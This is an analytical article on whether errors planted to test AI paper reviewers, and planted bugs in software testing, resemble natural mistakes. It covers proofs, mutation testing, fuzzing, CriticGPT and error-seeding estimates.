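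None of the reviewer systems responded significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless changes. To check that the method could detect a response, the researchers also simulated a reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score, and it showed a clear difference on all three measures. The real systems had no measurable success for artifacts to inflate. But they used models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, and newer models may respond differently.

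The control was important because harmless changes altered the reviews a great deal. In a sample of 48 papers, the points in a review of the original overlapped with those in a review of a harmlessly changed version by 27% to 57%, depending on the system. A tester who compared only the original and the flawed version could have mistaken this instability for a reaction to the flaw.

However, the control doesn't isolate the style of the planted errors, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the flaws and Microsoft's Phi-4 made the harmless changes. The flaws were also attached to particular claims, while the harmless changes were made to random paragraphs. A closer control would have GPT-4o-mini reword the same claims without making them wrong.

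### Asking people whether errors look natural

An edit that people judge plausible may still look different from a natural error. Annotators for Dycke and Gurevych judged 91.3% of the edits they examined to be plausible. For the AAAI-26 test, two people inspected 35 planted errors and agreed that 22 were valid errors a review should mention and 9 were too minor to need mentioning. Neither check compared the planted errors with natural ones.

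Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLFEC*, compared planted errors with natural ones, though in professional Chinese writing on current affairs, finance, law and medicine rather than in research papers. Language models or automatic procedures planted most of the errors, and people created the grammatical ones. Two judges decided whether each of 200 planted and 200 natural errors looked natural or artificial. Both sets contained 50 errors of each of four types (word, grammar, punctuation and factual), so the judges could not use a difference in the mix of types to spot the planted ones.

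| | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| First judge called them natural | 71.5% | 89.5% |
| Second judge called them natural | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| The judges gave the same label | 84.0% | 80.0% |

The 71.5% is hard to interpret without the natural errors for comparison, because the first judge also called 10.5% of the natural errors artificial, and the second called 20.5% of them artificial. Across both sets, the first judge classified 59% of the errors correctly and the second 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The first judge could tell the sets apart to some extent, but the second judge's eight-point difference between the sets could be due to chance.

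If the judges had assigned labels independently at these rates, they would have agreed on about 59% of the planted errors and 73% of the natural ones. They actually agreed on far more of the planted errors but only slightly more of the natural ones. This suggests that a minority of the planted errors had a recognizable oddity that both judges noticed.

A language model might still find traces that people miss. People who judge errors one at a time also learn little about how densely they are packed, and this collection has a very high density of 48.94 errors per 10,000 characters. When Kai and colleagues ran three commercial proofreading tools on published professional texts and checked the results by hand, they confirmed an average of 4.06 errors per 10,000 characters. The tools surely missed some errors, but they would have had to miss more than nine in ten for the densities to be equal.

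### Using papers the model has not seen

A tester can keep a model from remembering the original paper by using host papers that appeared after the model's training data ends. Xi and colleagues chose conference papers first posted after January 2025. Four of their five models had stated training cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2025. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a cutoff of March 2025, so it could have seen some of the papers, although it still scored low. Even a model with an earlier cutoff may have seen the papers, because the cutoff usually refers to the main stage of training and developers may add newer text later.

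This protection expires as new models come out. A tester reusing an old set can at least compare detection rates on older and newer host papers, provided the same model planted the same types of error in both. A much higher rate on the older papers would suggest that memory is helping the tested model find the errors. SciCoQA allows only a rough version of this comparison. Models did worse on its newest papers, but those results combine natural and planted mismatches and could also reflect differences between the papers.

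Using new papers doesn't protect against web search, because a reviewer system can look up the original even if it was posted yesterday. Turning search off would prevent this, but it would also stop the system from checking citations, which is a legitimate way to find errors. It is better to block access to the host paper, including preprints and copies on other sites, and leave the papers it cites available.

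## Do planted mistakes in proofs resemble real ones?

A planted error can be free of artifacts and still not represent the errors authors make. Testers mostly plant wrong symbols in proofs, and finding a wrong symbol takes a different kind of checking from finding a wrong idea. Authors do get symbols wrong, as in the reversed inequalities that Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) found before submission. But a proof can also fail because its author believes a false lemma, uses a theorem outside its conditions, forgets a case, or calls a step obvious when it isn't.

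Zubeldia and colleagues give nine examples of their mathematical edits to astrophysics papers, and all nine change a formula but leave the argument around it as it was. One flips the sign of a minor term, one turns a sum into a product, and one replaces γ² = 1/(1 − v²), from special relativity, with γ² = 1/√(1 − v²).

Nguyen and colleagues plant similar edits in formulas, but they also plant errors of reasoning, such as missing cases. A proof might cover only x > 0 and then claim the result for every x. They also drop conditions from theorems. For example, a continuous function on a compact set (on the number line, one that is closed and bounded) is bounded. Removing the word "compact" makes this statement false, since f(x) = x is continuous on the whole line and grows without limit.

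These edits damage one step of a finished proof, whereas an author with a mistaken idea builds the rest of the proof on it.

### One proof, two mistakes

Take the theorem that if n² is divisible by 6, then so is the whole number n. A correct proof has four steps.

1. Since 6 divides n², so do 2 and 3.
2. If a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors. So 2 and 3 both divide n.
3. Write n = 2a. Since 3 divides 2a but not 2, it divides a.
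4. Write a = 3b. Then n = 6b.

A tester might plant a slip in step 4 by changing a = 3b to a = 3 + b. A checker can find it by substituting the new expression into n = 2a, which gives 6 + 2b instead of the 6b on the same line, and can repair the proof by deleting the plus sign. Computer algebra software could find the mismatch without any information about what the theorem means.

Now suppose an author believes that step 2 holds for every number, prime or not. That author would write a shorter proof of a more general theorem, that if n² is divisible by m, then so is n:

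- m divides n × n. A number that divides a product clearly divides one of the factors, and here both factors are n.

The proof doesn't contradict itself, and there is nothing to calculate. The checker has to doubt the word "clearly" and look for a counterexample. The number 4 divides 2 × 2 but doesn't divide 2, so the step is false.

The checker must then work out which values of m the theorem still holds for. For m = 6 it is true, and the four-step proof repairs the argument. For m = 12 it is false, because 12 divides 6² = 36 but not 6. In general, the theorem holds only when no square larger than 1 divides m. The author has to weaken the theorem and recheck every later result that uses it.

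*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that forces a model to do some of this work. The model rewrites a proof as separate modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, then checks them one at a time. When a module relies on an earlier result, the model takes that result as given but checks that its conditions are met. In the false proof above, the claim about products could become a module supported only by the word "clearly", which would make the claim harder to skip.

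The method helps less when the author misremembers a claim cited from a textbook, because the paper then contains no argument for the claim, and checking it requires knowing the correct version. Zubeldia and colleagues make a similar point about their reviewer system, Skepthical. A derivation can be consistent throughout and still start from a wrong equation, so Skepthical uses a second model to compare starting equations with their standard forms.

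### Deciding what counts as an error

A tester could also change "a prime" to "a number" in step 2 of the correct proof, which would then state the same false lemma as the natural error. But the proof uses the lemma only for 2 and 3, which are prime, so the argument still works and the theorem is still true. A reviewer who ignores the change should lose a point only if the tester is counting false statements, rather than broken arguments or false theorems.

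Nguyen and colleagues try to exclude harmless edits. Their checking model is meant to reject an edit that drops a condition unless the paper visibly relies on that condition elsewhere, and to reject one that removes a case if the remaining cases already force the conclusion. In their manual check, they judged nine of ten reasoning errors and eight of ten formula edits valid, but this didn't measure how many of the theorems were still true.

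Most theorems with errors planted in their proofs were probably still true, if the original papers were sound and the edit changed only the proof. Looking for a counterexample is one good way to check a doubtful theorem. It can expose a natural error that has led to a false theorem, but it will find nothing when the error was planted in the proof of a true one.

In a withdrawal note, an author may name the result that failed without saying why. If the author writes that Theorem 2 is wrong and a reviewer criticizes Lemma 1, the tester may be unable to tell whether the lemma is why the theorem fails. *Beyond Imitation* reports a similar problem even on Zhang and Abernethy's filtered set. Some reviews identified a real problem in the paper but didn't exactly match the author's comment, so the strict scoring rule would count them as misses.

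Even a specific withdrawal note can be misleading. Zhang and Abernethy found several that contained the same phrase, "a crucial sign error in equation 1". They suspected that arXiv had once supplied the wording as a template, so they excluded those papers. Taking these notes at face value would have overstated how often sign errors invalidate real papers.

Corrected papers are another source of natural errors. Barkallah and colleagues collected 109 errors that authors had later fixed in 100 arXiv mathematics papers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a set of 717 issues, drawn mostly from corrections in later versions of papers. It classes only 47 as serious and 224 as overclaims. According to the report, inserted errors can be "esoteric or unnatural".

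Corrections probably contain too many errors that somebody could repair, just as withdrawals contain too few.

### Scores on planted mathematics

Given long reviewing instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 75.6% of the mathematical errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers and 91.1% of those in machine-learning papers. The margins of error are about 12 points for astrophysics and 10 for machine learning, so chance could explain much of the difference. The machine-learning papers also had fewer displayed equations (a median of 5, compared with 12), and their errors were written by a different model from the one used for astrophysics.

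Nguyen and colleagues report a much lower score of 47.3% for edits to formulas. This figure covers only GPT-5.5 inside the reviewer system OpenAIReview, on 24 papers, and its confidence interval runs from 34% to 61%. The system's instructions list sign and index errors among the things to check, so the score isn't low because the instructions left them out.

Long instructions don't explain the gap between the two tests either. With a single simple prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 45.8% of the formula edits in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, compared with 73.8% and 77.8% of the mathematical errors in the two fields that Zubeldia and colleagues studied. Several other differences could matter:

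- **Severity.** About a third of the mathematical errors planted by Zubeldia and colleagues are blatant by design. Nguyen and colleagues have no such quota.
- **Crowding.** Each altered paper has four errors in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues and dozens in the one by Nguyen and colleagues.
- **Scoring.** Nguyen and colleagues require the reviewer to quote the altered text as well as explain the error. A reviewer that notices two conflicting formulas but quotes the unaltered one gets no credit.
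- **Reasoning.** Nguyen and colleagues ran their models without reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. That probably hurts most on algebra.

Neither group varied these one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes.

OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 did better on planted errors of reasoning, catching 70.0%. This is very thin evidence that a broken argument is easier to find than a wrong symbol, because the figure apparently rests on 20 errors in two papers. The published confidence interval runs from 64.3% to 83.3%, which is what 9 catches out of 14 in one paper and 5 out of 6 in the other would give. The results for the other three systems fit the same split.

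The results for four cheaper models on all 74 papers are inconclusive. Using OpenAIReview, the models caught 54.4% of the reasoning errors and between 49.1% and 68.3% of each of the four kinds of formula edit. But the cases listed by type add up to 8,315, not the stated total of 9,285, so the rates by type may be wrong.

Complaints about mathematics are the most likely to be false alarms. When the stronger systems in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues reviewed clean copies, 30% of their mathematical complaints about astrophysics papers and 67% of those about machine-learning papers were judged false, compared with 3% of general complaints. Skepthical's own mathematics module made these judgements, partly with computer algebra, which is better suited to checking a disputed formula than a complaint that an argument is missing.

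### Scores on natural proof errors

The table gives the main results on errors that authors made themselves. The first row covers all kinds of critical error in a set of withdrawn papers, about three-quarters of them in mathematics and physics. The other rows cover equation and proof errors from SPOT, the collection by Son and colleagues.

| Natural errors | Reviewer | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
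| Withdrawn papers (245) | o3, 2025 | 48.2% |
| SPOT, all fields (37 errors) | o3, four attempts, 2025 | 62.6% |
| SPOT, all fields (37 errors) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, four attempts, 2025 | 36.4% |
| SPOT, mathematics and computer science (29 errors) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one reading, 2026 | 55.2% |
| SPOT, mathematics and computer science (29 errors) | PAT, 2026 | 89.7% |

The four other models that Son and colleagues compared by error type all stayed below 5% on equations and proofs, even with four attempts.

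A rough comparison between planted and natural errors is possible because Zubeldia and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. With their long instructions, it caught 45.2% of the planted mathematical errors in astrophysics and 62.2% in machine learning. Its 55.2% on natural errors falls between the two. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, it caught only 2.4% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 11.1% in machine learning.

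So these figures provide no evidence that Gemini finds planted mathematical errors more easily than natural ones. The instructions made a far larger difference than whether the errors were planted. But the papers and scoring rules also differed, and the model may have seen some of SPOT's published corrections during training.

An average over SPOT's equation and proof errors also combines simple slips with deep gaps, and a model may be much better at finding one than the other. In one case, which may not be typical, o3 missed the gap in the withdrawn paper by Petersen and Tommasi, a kind of error that testers rarely plant. It instead reported an extra "−ℓ" in a standard formula, which is the kind of error they do plant. The formula was correct, but it rarely appears online in the form the paper needed, which may have misled the model.

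### Proofs written by models

Several recent tests use faulty proofs written by AI models. Nobody planted these errors, but they come from a different population than mathematicians' errors, so we shouldn't combine the two.

Barkallah and colleagues used one such set, Hard2Verify, which contains 200 proofs that leading models wrote for 80 competition problems, with every step marked right or wrong. They describe a faulty solution to an Olympiad problem in which a lemma shows that a set S can't contain both d and −d, but a later step uses the lemma as if it showed that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. A mathematician could also make this mistake, which is much closer to believing a false lemma than to flipping a sign.

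OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify, whether it read the whole proof or checked separate modules. The researchers combined up to eight runs and counted a step as flagged if any run flagged it, which raises the detection rate but also produces more false alarms. The arXiv papers, which contain errors that their authors later corrected, are longer and harder, and on these the modular method found clearly more errors than reading the whole proof.

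The 90% is a poor guide to how many mathematicians' errors a model would catch. Competition proofs are short, and the model gets them already divided into steps. Their errors have also been filtered less, because a mathematician can abandon an argument that won't work, while a model may produce a proof whenever asked, even if the statement is false. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test that measures how often models claim they can prove false statements.

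Research-level proofs written by models are a closer comparison. Barkallah and colleagues built a set of these from First Proof, a project in which expert referees reported on AI attempts at research problems. Checking modules separately again worked better than reading the whole proof. But the set has only 16 proofs with 24 errors, and a model wrote every proof.

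## Do planted bugs in analysis code resemble real ones?

Many empirical results depend on analysis code, and a mistake in that code may not be visible in the paper. There is little direct evidence on whether planted bugs in analysis code resemble the ones researchers make. But software testers have compared planted and real bugs in ordinary programs since at least 2005. Most of their planted bugs are in mutants, which are copies of a program with one small change made automatically, often as simple as a wrong sign in a formula.

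### How mutants work

Course notes on mutation testing, *Lecture 2*, use a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, a and b. Its body needs only three lines:

```
if a < b:
    return a
return b
```

A program can make several mutants of it:

- **Change `<` to `>`.** The function now returns the larger number. A test that enters 1 and 2 and expects 1 gets 2, so it detects the mutant.
- **Delete the first two lines.** The function now always returns the second number. The test with 1 and 2 detects this as well, but a test with 2 and 1 doesn't, because the second number happens to be the right answer.
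- **Change `<` to `<=`.** The function now returns a instead of b when the two are equal. Since they are the same number, no test can detect the mutant.

The mutation score is the share of mutants that a test suite detects, like a reviewer's detection rate for planted errors. A mutant that no test can detect lowers the maximum score, just as a planted error that isn't really an error does for a reviewer. Testers want to know whether a suite that catches many mutants also catches many of the bugs that programmers make.

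### Hand-planted, automatic and real bugs

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared real bugs, hand-planted bugs and mutants across eight programs. One program, Space, came from the European Space Agency with 38 real bugs found during testing and use. The other seven were much smaller and contained bugs that ten people had planted by hand, trying to make them realistic. The researchers made mutants of all eight programs by changing constants, swapping operators, reversing conditions and deleting statements. They then drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests for each program.

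| | Bugs | Average share of bugs detected | Average share of mutants detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 38 real | 77% | 75% |
| Seven smaller programs | 132 planted by hand | 63% to 93% | 90% to 99% |

In the program Space, mutants were about as easy to detect as the real bugs. In the smaller programs, the test suites' detection rate was on average 22 percentage points lower for hand-planted bugs than for mutants.

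Only one program, Space, had real bugs, and it was more than ten times as long as any of the others, so the choice of program might explain the contrast. Andrews and colleagues checked this by comparing how often a single random test detected each kind of bug. It detected an average real bug in Space 14% of the time and an average hand-planted bug 3.5% of the time. But the mutants in Space were harder to detect than those in most of the smaller programs, so better tests alone didn't explain the difference. They concluded that the hand-planted bugs were unusually hard to detect.

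The hand-planted bugs were hard at least partly because they had been filtered. The people who built that collection discarded about 38% of the suggested bugs because too many tests detected them, and another 18% because they were too hard. When building FLAWS, Xi and colleagues also removed errors that a model found easily. The result therefore doesn't show that people naturally plant harder bugs than programs do.

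Similar averages also don't show that the test suites that catch more mutants catch more real bugs. Suites could catch an average of 75% of mutants and 77% of real bugs even if the two rates were unrelated from suite to suite.

### Which real bugs have a matching mutant?

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, tested the link more directly, using 357 real bugs from five Java programs. They started with 1,179 revisions that developers had marked as bug fixes, and kept those where a test exposed the bug and they could separate the fix from unrelated changes.

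For each real bug, one study compared two test suites that were identical except that one had an extra test, which exposed the bug. If planted bugs (mutants) are a good substitute for real ones, the suite with the extra test should also detect more mutants. It did for 73% of the real bugs.

That figure makes mutants look somewhat better than they are, because a new test often runs code that no earlier test ran, and it will then detect mutants in that code whatever the real bug was like. New tests that ran new code detected more mutants in 94% of cases, and 28 more on average. Tests that ran only code already covered by other tests detected more in 59% of cases, and only two more on average. Just and colleagues also generated about 35,000 test suites automatically. Whether a suite caught a real bug was more closely related to its mutation score, the share of mutants it detected, than to the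 share of the program's statements it ran.

The researchers then examined the 95 bugs that had no matching mutant. A stronger version of an existing mutation rule would have helped with 25 of them, and a new rule would have helped with seven. For the other 63, they could think of no obvious rule that would produce a match.

| Program | Real bugs | No matching mutant | No obvious rule would produce one |
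|---|---|---|---|
| JFreeChart | 26 | 8 | 2 (8%) |
| Closure Compiler | 133 | 31 | 18 (14%) |
| Commons Math | 106 | 38 | 30 (28%) |
| Joda-Time | 27 | 7 | 5 (19%) |
| Commons Lang | 65 | 11 | 8 (12%) |

Commons Math, a library for numerical calculations, is the closest of the five programs to analysis code. Of its bugs, 28% could not be imitated by any obvious rule, compared with 13% for the other four programs combined. It is only one library, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

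One Commons Math bug shows how hard such mistakes can be to notice. The code had to raise 2π to the power −d/2, where d, the number of dimensions, is a whole number. Java drops the fraction when it divides one whole number by another, so with three dimensions the exponent became −1 instead of −1.5, and the result was 0.159 instead of 0.063. Both are ordinary positive numbers, and the program doesn't crash. Just and colleagues counted this among the bugs that need a new mutation rule.

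Their collection contains only bugs that a developer noticed and a test exposed, which is the usual bias of collections of known errors.

### Planted bugs in the wrong place

In security testing, planted bugs can be much easier to find than real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets, using more than 80 years of processor time. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and record which ones make it crash. On the 16 targets from a bug-finding competition, the fuzzers together found 828 of 978 planted bugs but none of the 50 real bugs already reported in these programs. In tcpdump, which analyses network traffic, they found 59 of 76 planted bugs and none of 28 real ones.

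Bundt and colleagues think the bugs' locations may explain this. Most of the planted bugs came from LAVA, a tool that runs a program on an example input and tracks what happens. It looks for parts of the input that barely affect the program's behaviour, then adds code that crashes the program when those parts take a particular value. Its bugs therefore lie along a path that ordinary inputs follow, which fuzzers explore first, while the real bugs were in very different places.

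The tool plants bugs along a real run so that the tester can be sure some input triggers them. Bugs planted elsewhere lack that guarantee. One target, a JPEG decoder, had 97 bugs planted just beyond the code that earlier inputs had reached. The fuzzers found one of them, and some of the others may be impossible to trigger. Testers who plant errors in papers make a similar choice when they require evidence within the paper.

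A later version of LAVA made the crash depend on a relation between three values, such as xy − z = C, instead of a single value. This made the bugs harder to find, but they were still much easier to find than the real ones. Because no fuzzer found a real bug, the experiment can't show whether the fuzzers that find the most planted bugs would also find the most real ones.

### More natural mutants

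Researchers have used language models to make mutants more like real bugs, but they disagree about whether the changed code should be improbable or fit its surroundings. *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better* (2016) ranks possible changes by how probable the resulting code is under a simple language model. The least probable come first, because earlier research had found that improbable code contains more bugs. *μBERT* (2022) instead uses a language model to write changes that fit the code on both sides. Jimenez and colleagues had used a simpler measure of naturalness to select mutants from an existing set.

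Testers mainly want mutants that lead them to real bugs, so natural-looking code isn't a goal in itself. *On Comparing Mutation Testing Tools through Learning based Mutant Selection* compares μBERT with PIT, which applies fixed rules, and IBIR, which uses bug reports to guide its changes. IBIR's mutants revealed about 90% of the bugs in a collection of real Java bugs, μBERT's about 74% and PIT's about 73%.

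PIT produced 3.2 times as many mutants as μBERT, and IBIR produced about twice as many as PIT. Some of IBIR's lead may come from producing more mutants. μBERT did about as well as PIT with far fewer, so its individual mutants seem more useful, but the language model barely increased the share of real bugs that the whole set revealed.

Another approach is to learn from past bugs which mutants are worth keeping. *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (2018) reports that mutants selected using simple features of the program revealed 6% to 34% more real bugs than randomly selected ones. This helps in choosing among mutants that a tool can already make, but not with bugs that no mutation rule can imitate.

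### What is different about analysis code

The studies of mutants measure whether tests detect bugs by running the program and comparing its output with a known answer. Analysis code rarely comes with such tests, because researchers run the analysis to learn the answer. A reviewer has to find the bug by reading the code or noticing that a result looks odd. So although mutants and real bugs are about equally easy for test suites to detect, they may not be equally easy for a reader to find.

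Many plausible mistakes in an analysis produce no error message:

- **A wrong merge.** A researcher joins a table of 1,000 firms to a list in which 50 of them appear twice. The result has 1,050 rows, and those 50 firms count double.
- **A miscoded missing value.** A survey records satisfaction from 1 to 7 and uses 9 for "no answer". If a tenth of people didn't answer and the rest average 4.0, leaving the nines in raises the average to 4.5.
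- **Dropped rows.** A filter keeps only firms with complete accounts and so removes many that went bankrupt.
- **The wrong variable.** The paper describes sales per employee, but the code uses total sales.

Ordinary mutation rules could create some of these bugs. Deleting the line that turns nines into missing values is a statement deletion, and replacing one variable with another is also easy to automate. The wrong merge is different because it depends on the data. The same line of code is correct if each firm appears once in the list and wrong if some appear twice, so a reviewer who sees only the code may have no way to find the bug. A tester could plant it by duplicating rows in the data without changing the code.

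Planting a bug in analysis code avoids the mismatch between methods and results that comes from editing only a paper's text, because the tester can rerun the altered code and put the new numbers into the tables.

The paper's conclusion may not change after such a rerun. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) gives some idea of how often that might happen. AI agents rebuilt the analyses of 324 papers on 13 events, such as rule changes, that affected some firms more than others. The agents then repeated each analysis with different defensible choices of sample, variables and statistical method, typically in 192 combinations.

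For 114 papers, the agents came close to the published estimate and could identify the original choices. With those choices, the estimate kept its sign and was statistically significant in 81% of the papers. Changing one choice lowered this to an average of 64%, and changing three or more lowered it to 47%. Many of these changes alter the code about as much as a small bug would, though they aren't bugs. If bugs have similar effects, many planted ones would not change a paper's main conclusion.

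In the same results, the definition of the outcome was the most influential choice in 21% of the papers where any choice mattered, more often than any other choice. Another definition may be reasonable, so a planted "wrong variable" that changes the definition is clearly an error only if the paper states which one it uses.

### What reproduction attempts find

Reproduction projects could in principle show which bugs researchers make, but a failed reproduction doesn't identify a bug. Gao and Xiao cite a project that reran the code of 168 finance research teams on the same raw data and got exactly the same results only 52% of the time. Different software versions, missing files or random numbers can change a result, and rerunning code won't reveal a bug that produces the same wrong result every time.

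Their own agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates, counting an estimate as reproduced if it was close to the published one, had the same sign and was statistically significant. The share was 83% when the agents had found some of the original data or code, but this covers only 18 papers. For most papers, the agents had to rebuild the data from the description, often from newer versions of the databases. Failures to reproduce an estimate could come from the original authors' mistakes, the agents' mistakes, vague descriptions or changes in the data.

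The most common difference was in the sample. Among the estimates that the agents failed to reproduce and for which both sample sizes were available, the number of observations differed by more than 1% in 87% of cases. Filters, merges and the handling of missing values determine that number, so two versions of an analysis at least tend to diverge at these steps. Sample sizes also differed for some of the estimates that the agents did reproduce.

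The project's best evidence on bugs concerns the agents' own code. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the analyses, and separate agents running on Opus checked them.

| Problem that a checking agent reported | Papers |
|---|---|
| The rebuilt sample departed from the paper's description in a way that an agent could fix | 246 of 324 |
| The code for the alternative analyses had an error that made the estimates unreliable | 49 of 324 |
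| That code had a serious problem affecting some estimates or their interpretation | 186 of 324 |
| The estimate missed the published value, and the agent found more than minor errors | 24 of 271 |

These errors are natural in the sense that nobody planted them, but AI agents made them, and human researchers may make different ones. The counts also aren't detection rates, because nobody knows how many errors the checking agents missed. Some reports may have been wrong, and the agents that fixed the code could dispute a serious finding if they had evidence against it.

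After other agents corrected the errors in the 24 papers in the last row, the new estimate for 14 of the papers came within 10% of the published value or matched it to within half a unit of its last printed digit. This is an independent sign that the errors were real. The checking agent had to write down each suspected error before calculating its effect, and it wasn't allowed to search for an analysis that came closer to the published number, so it is less likely that the agents adjusted the code until it matched.

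A published estimate can therefore serve as a rough test of rebuilt code, but it is a poor test of the authors' own code. If the authors merged their data incorrectly, an agent will match their number if it repeats the mistake but not if it merges the data correctly.

None of this gives a detection rate for natural bugs in researchers' code. SciCoQA doesn't supply one either, because it leaves out ordinary bugs.

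### Does training on planted bugs help with real ones?

A model can also learn from planted bugs, and what it learns may not carry over. In 2022, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev reported that trained bug detectors did well on synthetic bugs and poorly on real code. Two years later, OpenAI had more success with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that reviews code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained it:

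1. ChatGPT answers a programming question.
2. A paid contractor plants subtle bugs in the answer and describes each one as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also checks that an existing critic model misses each bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor rates several critiques of the altered code, including whether each one found the bugs.
4. A second model learns to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT learns to write critiques that this model scores highly.

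Researchers tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural bugs, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes. Contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. These percentages measure preferences, not detection rates. People were also stronger competitors on the natural bugs, each of which was included because a human rater had already noticed it. Those bugs were easier for people to catch and less severe on average.

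Better evidence that the training carried over comes from comparing CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT given a similar amount of training on ordinary data. On natural bugs, CriticGPT missed fewer serious problems and made fewer false or trivial complaints. In an automatic evaluation by GPT-4, critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs.

McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to. If so, planted bugs helped mainly because the contractors knew what the critic should find, and the bugs didn't have to resemble natural ones closely to be useful for training.

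The different mix of errors still did some harm. Before the researchers added a search over several possible critiques, CriticGPT did better on planted bugs than on natural ones, relative to the standard ChatGPT. On natural bugs, it could even miss more than ChatGPT, although ChatGPT had also received more training. CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A model trained on altered operators and deleted lines might similarly stop mentioning suspicious merges. Searching for longer critiques that still scored well made CriticGPT more thorough on both kinds of bug.

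The training seemed to help outside programming as well. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When it flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, and reading a critique may persuade someone to give a lower rating.

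Critiques from an early critic of this kind didn't significantly improve contractors' judgments on hard programming problems. The contractors saw two of a model's solutions, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had to say which was correct. The errors were natural, and automatic tests identified the wrong solution, so the experiment didn't depend on bugs that a person had already noticed.

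CriticGPT's training and main tests used short pieces of code in a single file, and McAleese and colleagues didn't study bugs spread over many lines. An analysis can run through several scripts and data files, and a bad merge in one of them may show up only as a slightly wrong number in another. CriticGPT is now an old model, and its successors may do much better on such problems.

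## What does a high score on planted errors show?

If a reviewer system catches 70% of the planted errors in a test, it can find errors of that kind, in papers of that kind, with the instructions it received. An editor usually wants to know how many of the authors' own mistakes the system will catch, how many of its complaints are right, and how safe it is to accept a paper that it doesn't criticize, but the 70% alone isn't enough to work out any of these.

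### The error-seeding estimate

Software engineers have long used planted bugs to estimate how many real bugs a program contains. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills and traces the method to counts of wild animals. Biologists catch and tag some fish, release them, and check what share of a later catch has tags.

A tester who plants S errors can do something similar. Suppose a reviewer finds s of the planted errors and n natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the reviewer should have found about the same share of each, so n/N = s/S, where N is the unknown number of natural errors. Rearranging gives the estimate

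N = nS/s

In the Air Force report's example, a program has 80 natural bugs and 20 planted ones. Someone finds 25 bugs, 6 planted and 19 natural, so the estimated number of natural bugs is 19 × 20/6 ≈ 63. That is 17 too low, even though the two kinds are equally easy to find. If five of the 25 had been planted, the estimate would have been exactly 80, and if four had been, it would have been 105.

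Small counts like these leave a wide margin of error. A standard 95% interval for a detection rate of 6 in 20 runs from about 15% to 52%, which corresponds to between 37 and 131 natural bugs. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate confidence limits for Mills's method. But Isoda (1995), in *A criticism on the capture-and-recapture method for software reliability assurance*, complained that most of the literature still gave a single number. A tester deciding whether to stop can't tell from a single number how confident to be that few bugs remain.

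### Why the estimate fails

Planting more errors narrows the estimate's margin of error, but it doesn't correct the estimate if natural errors are harder to find than planted ones. If a paper has N natural errors and a reviewer catches a share p of the planted errors and q of the natural ones, the reviewer finds n = qN natural errors. The formula then gives N × q/p, which is too low when q is less than p.

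A reviewer that catches 70% of planted errors and 41% of natural ones, roughly GPT-5's rates in SciCoQA, would find 41 of 100 natural errors. Dividing by the planted-error rate gives an estimated total of 41/0.70 ≈ 59 errors. That implies 59 − 41 = 18 errors remain, when the true number is 100 − 41 = 59. The estimated total is too low by a factor of 1.7, but the estimated number remaining, which matters more to an editor, is too low by a factor of more than three.

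The estimate of 6.5 objective mistakes per machine-learning paper, which follows from Bianchi and colleagues' results, also comes from error seeding. It assumes that GPT-5 catches natural errors at the same rate as their planted ones, 60%. If GPT-5's rate were lower on natural errors by the same proportion as in SciCoQA, it would catch about 35% of them, and the average paper would contain about 11 mistakes.

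The Air Force report explains how this kind of underestimate can arise. Suppose that 50 of the 100 natural errors are easy, with a detection rate of 80%, and 50 are hard, with a rate of 2%. The reviewer finds 41. If all the planted errors are easy, the estimate is 41/0.80 ≈ 51, only slightly more than the number of easy errors. The estimate can also be too high if the planted errors are harder than natural ones, which may happen when a tester keeps only those that a strong model missed, as Xi and colleagues did for FLAWS.

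*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports a direct test of the assumption on 408 versions of 17 Pascal programs, with one planted error in each version. Different people had written the programs to do the same job. The experimenters measured how hard an error was to find by how long the program ran, on average, before it failed. Some planted errors and some natural ones were extremely hard to find, and the experimenters took this as support for treating the two kinds as about equally difficult. That conclusion goes further than this evidence, since two groups can both include very hard errors and still have different averages. They also found that errors of the same type differed in difficulty, and that a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one.

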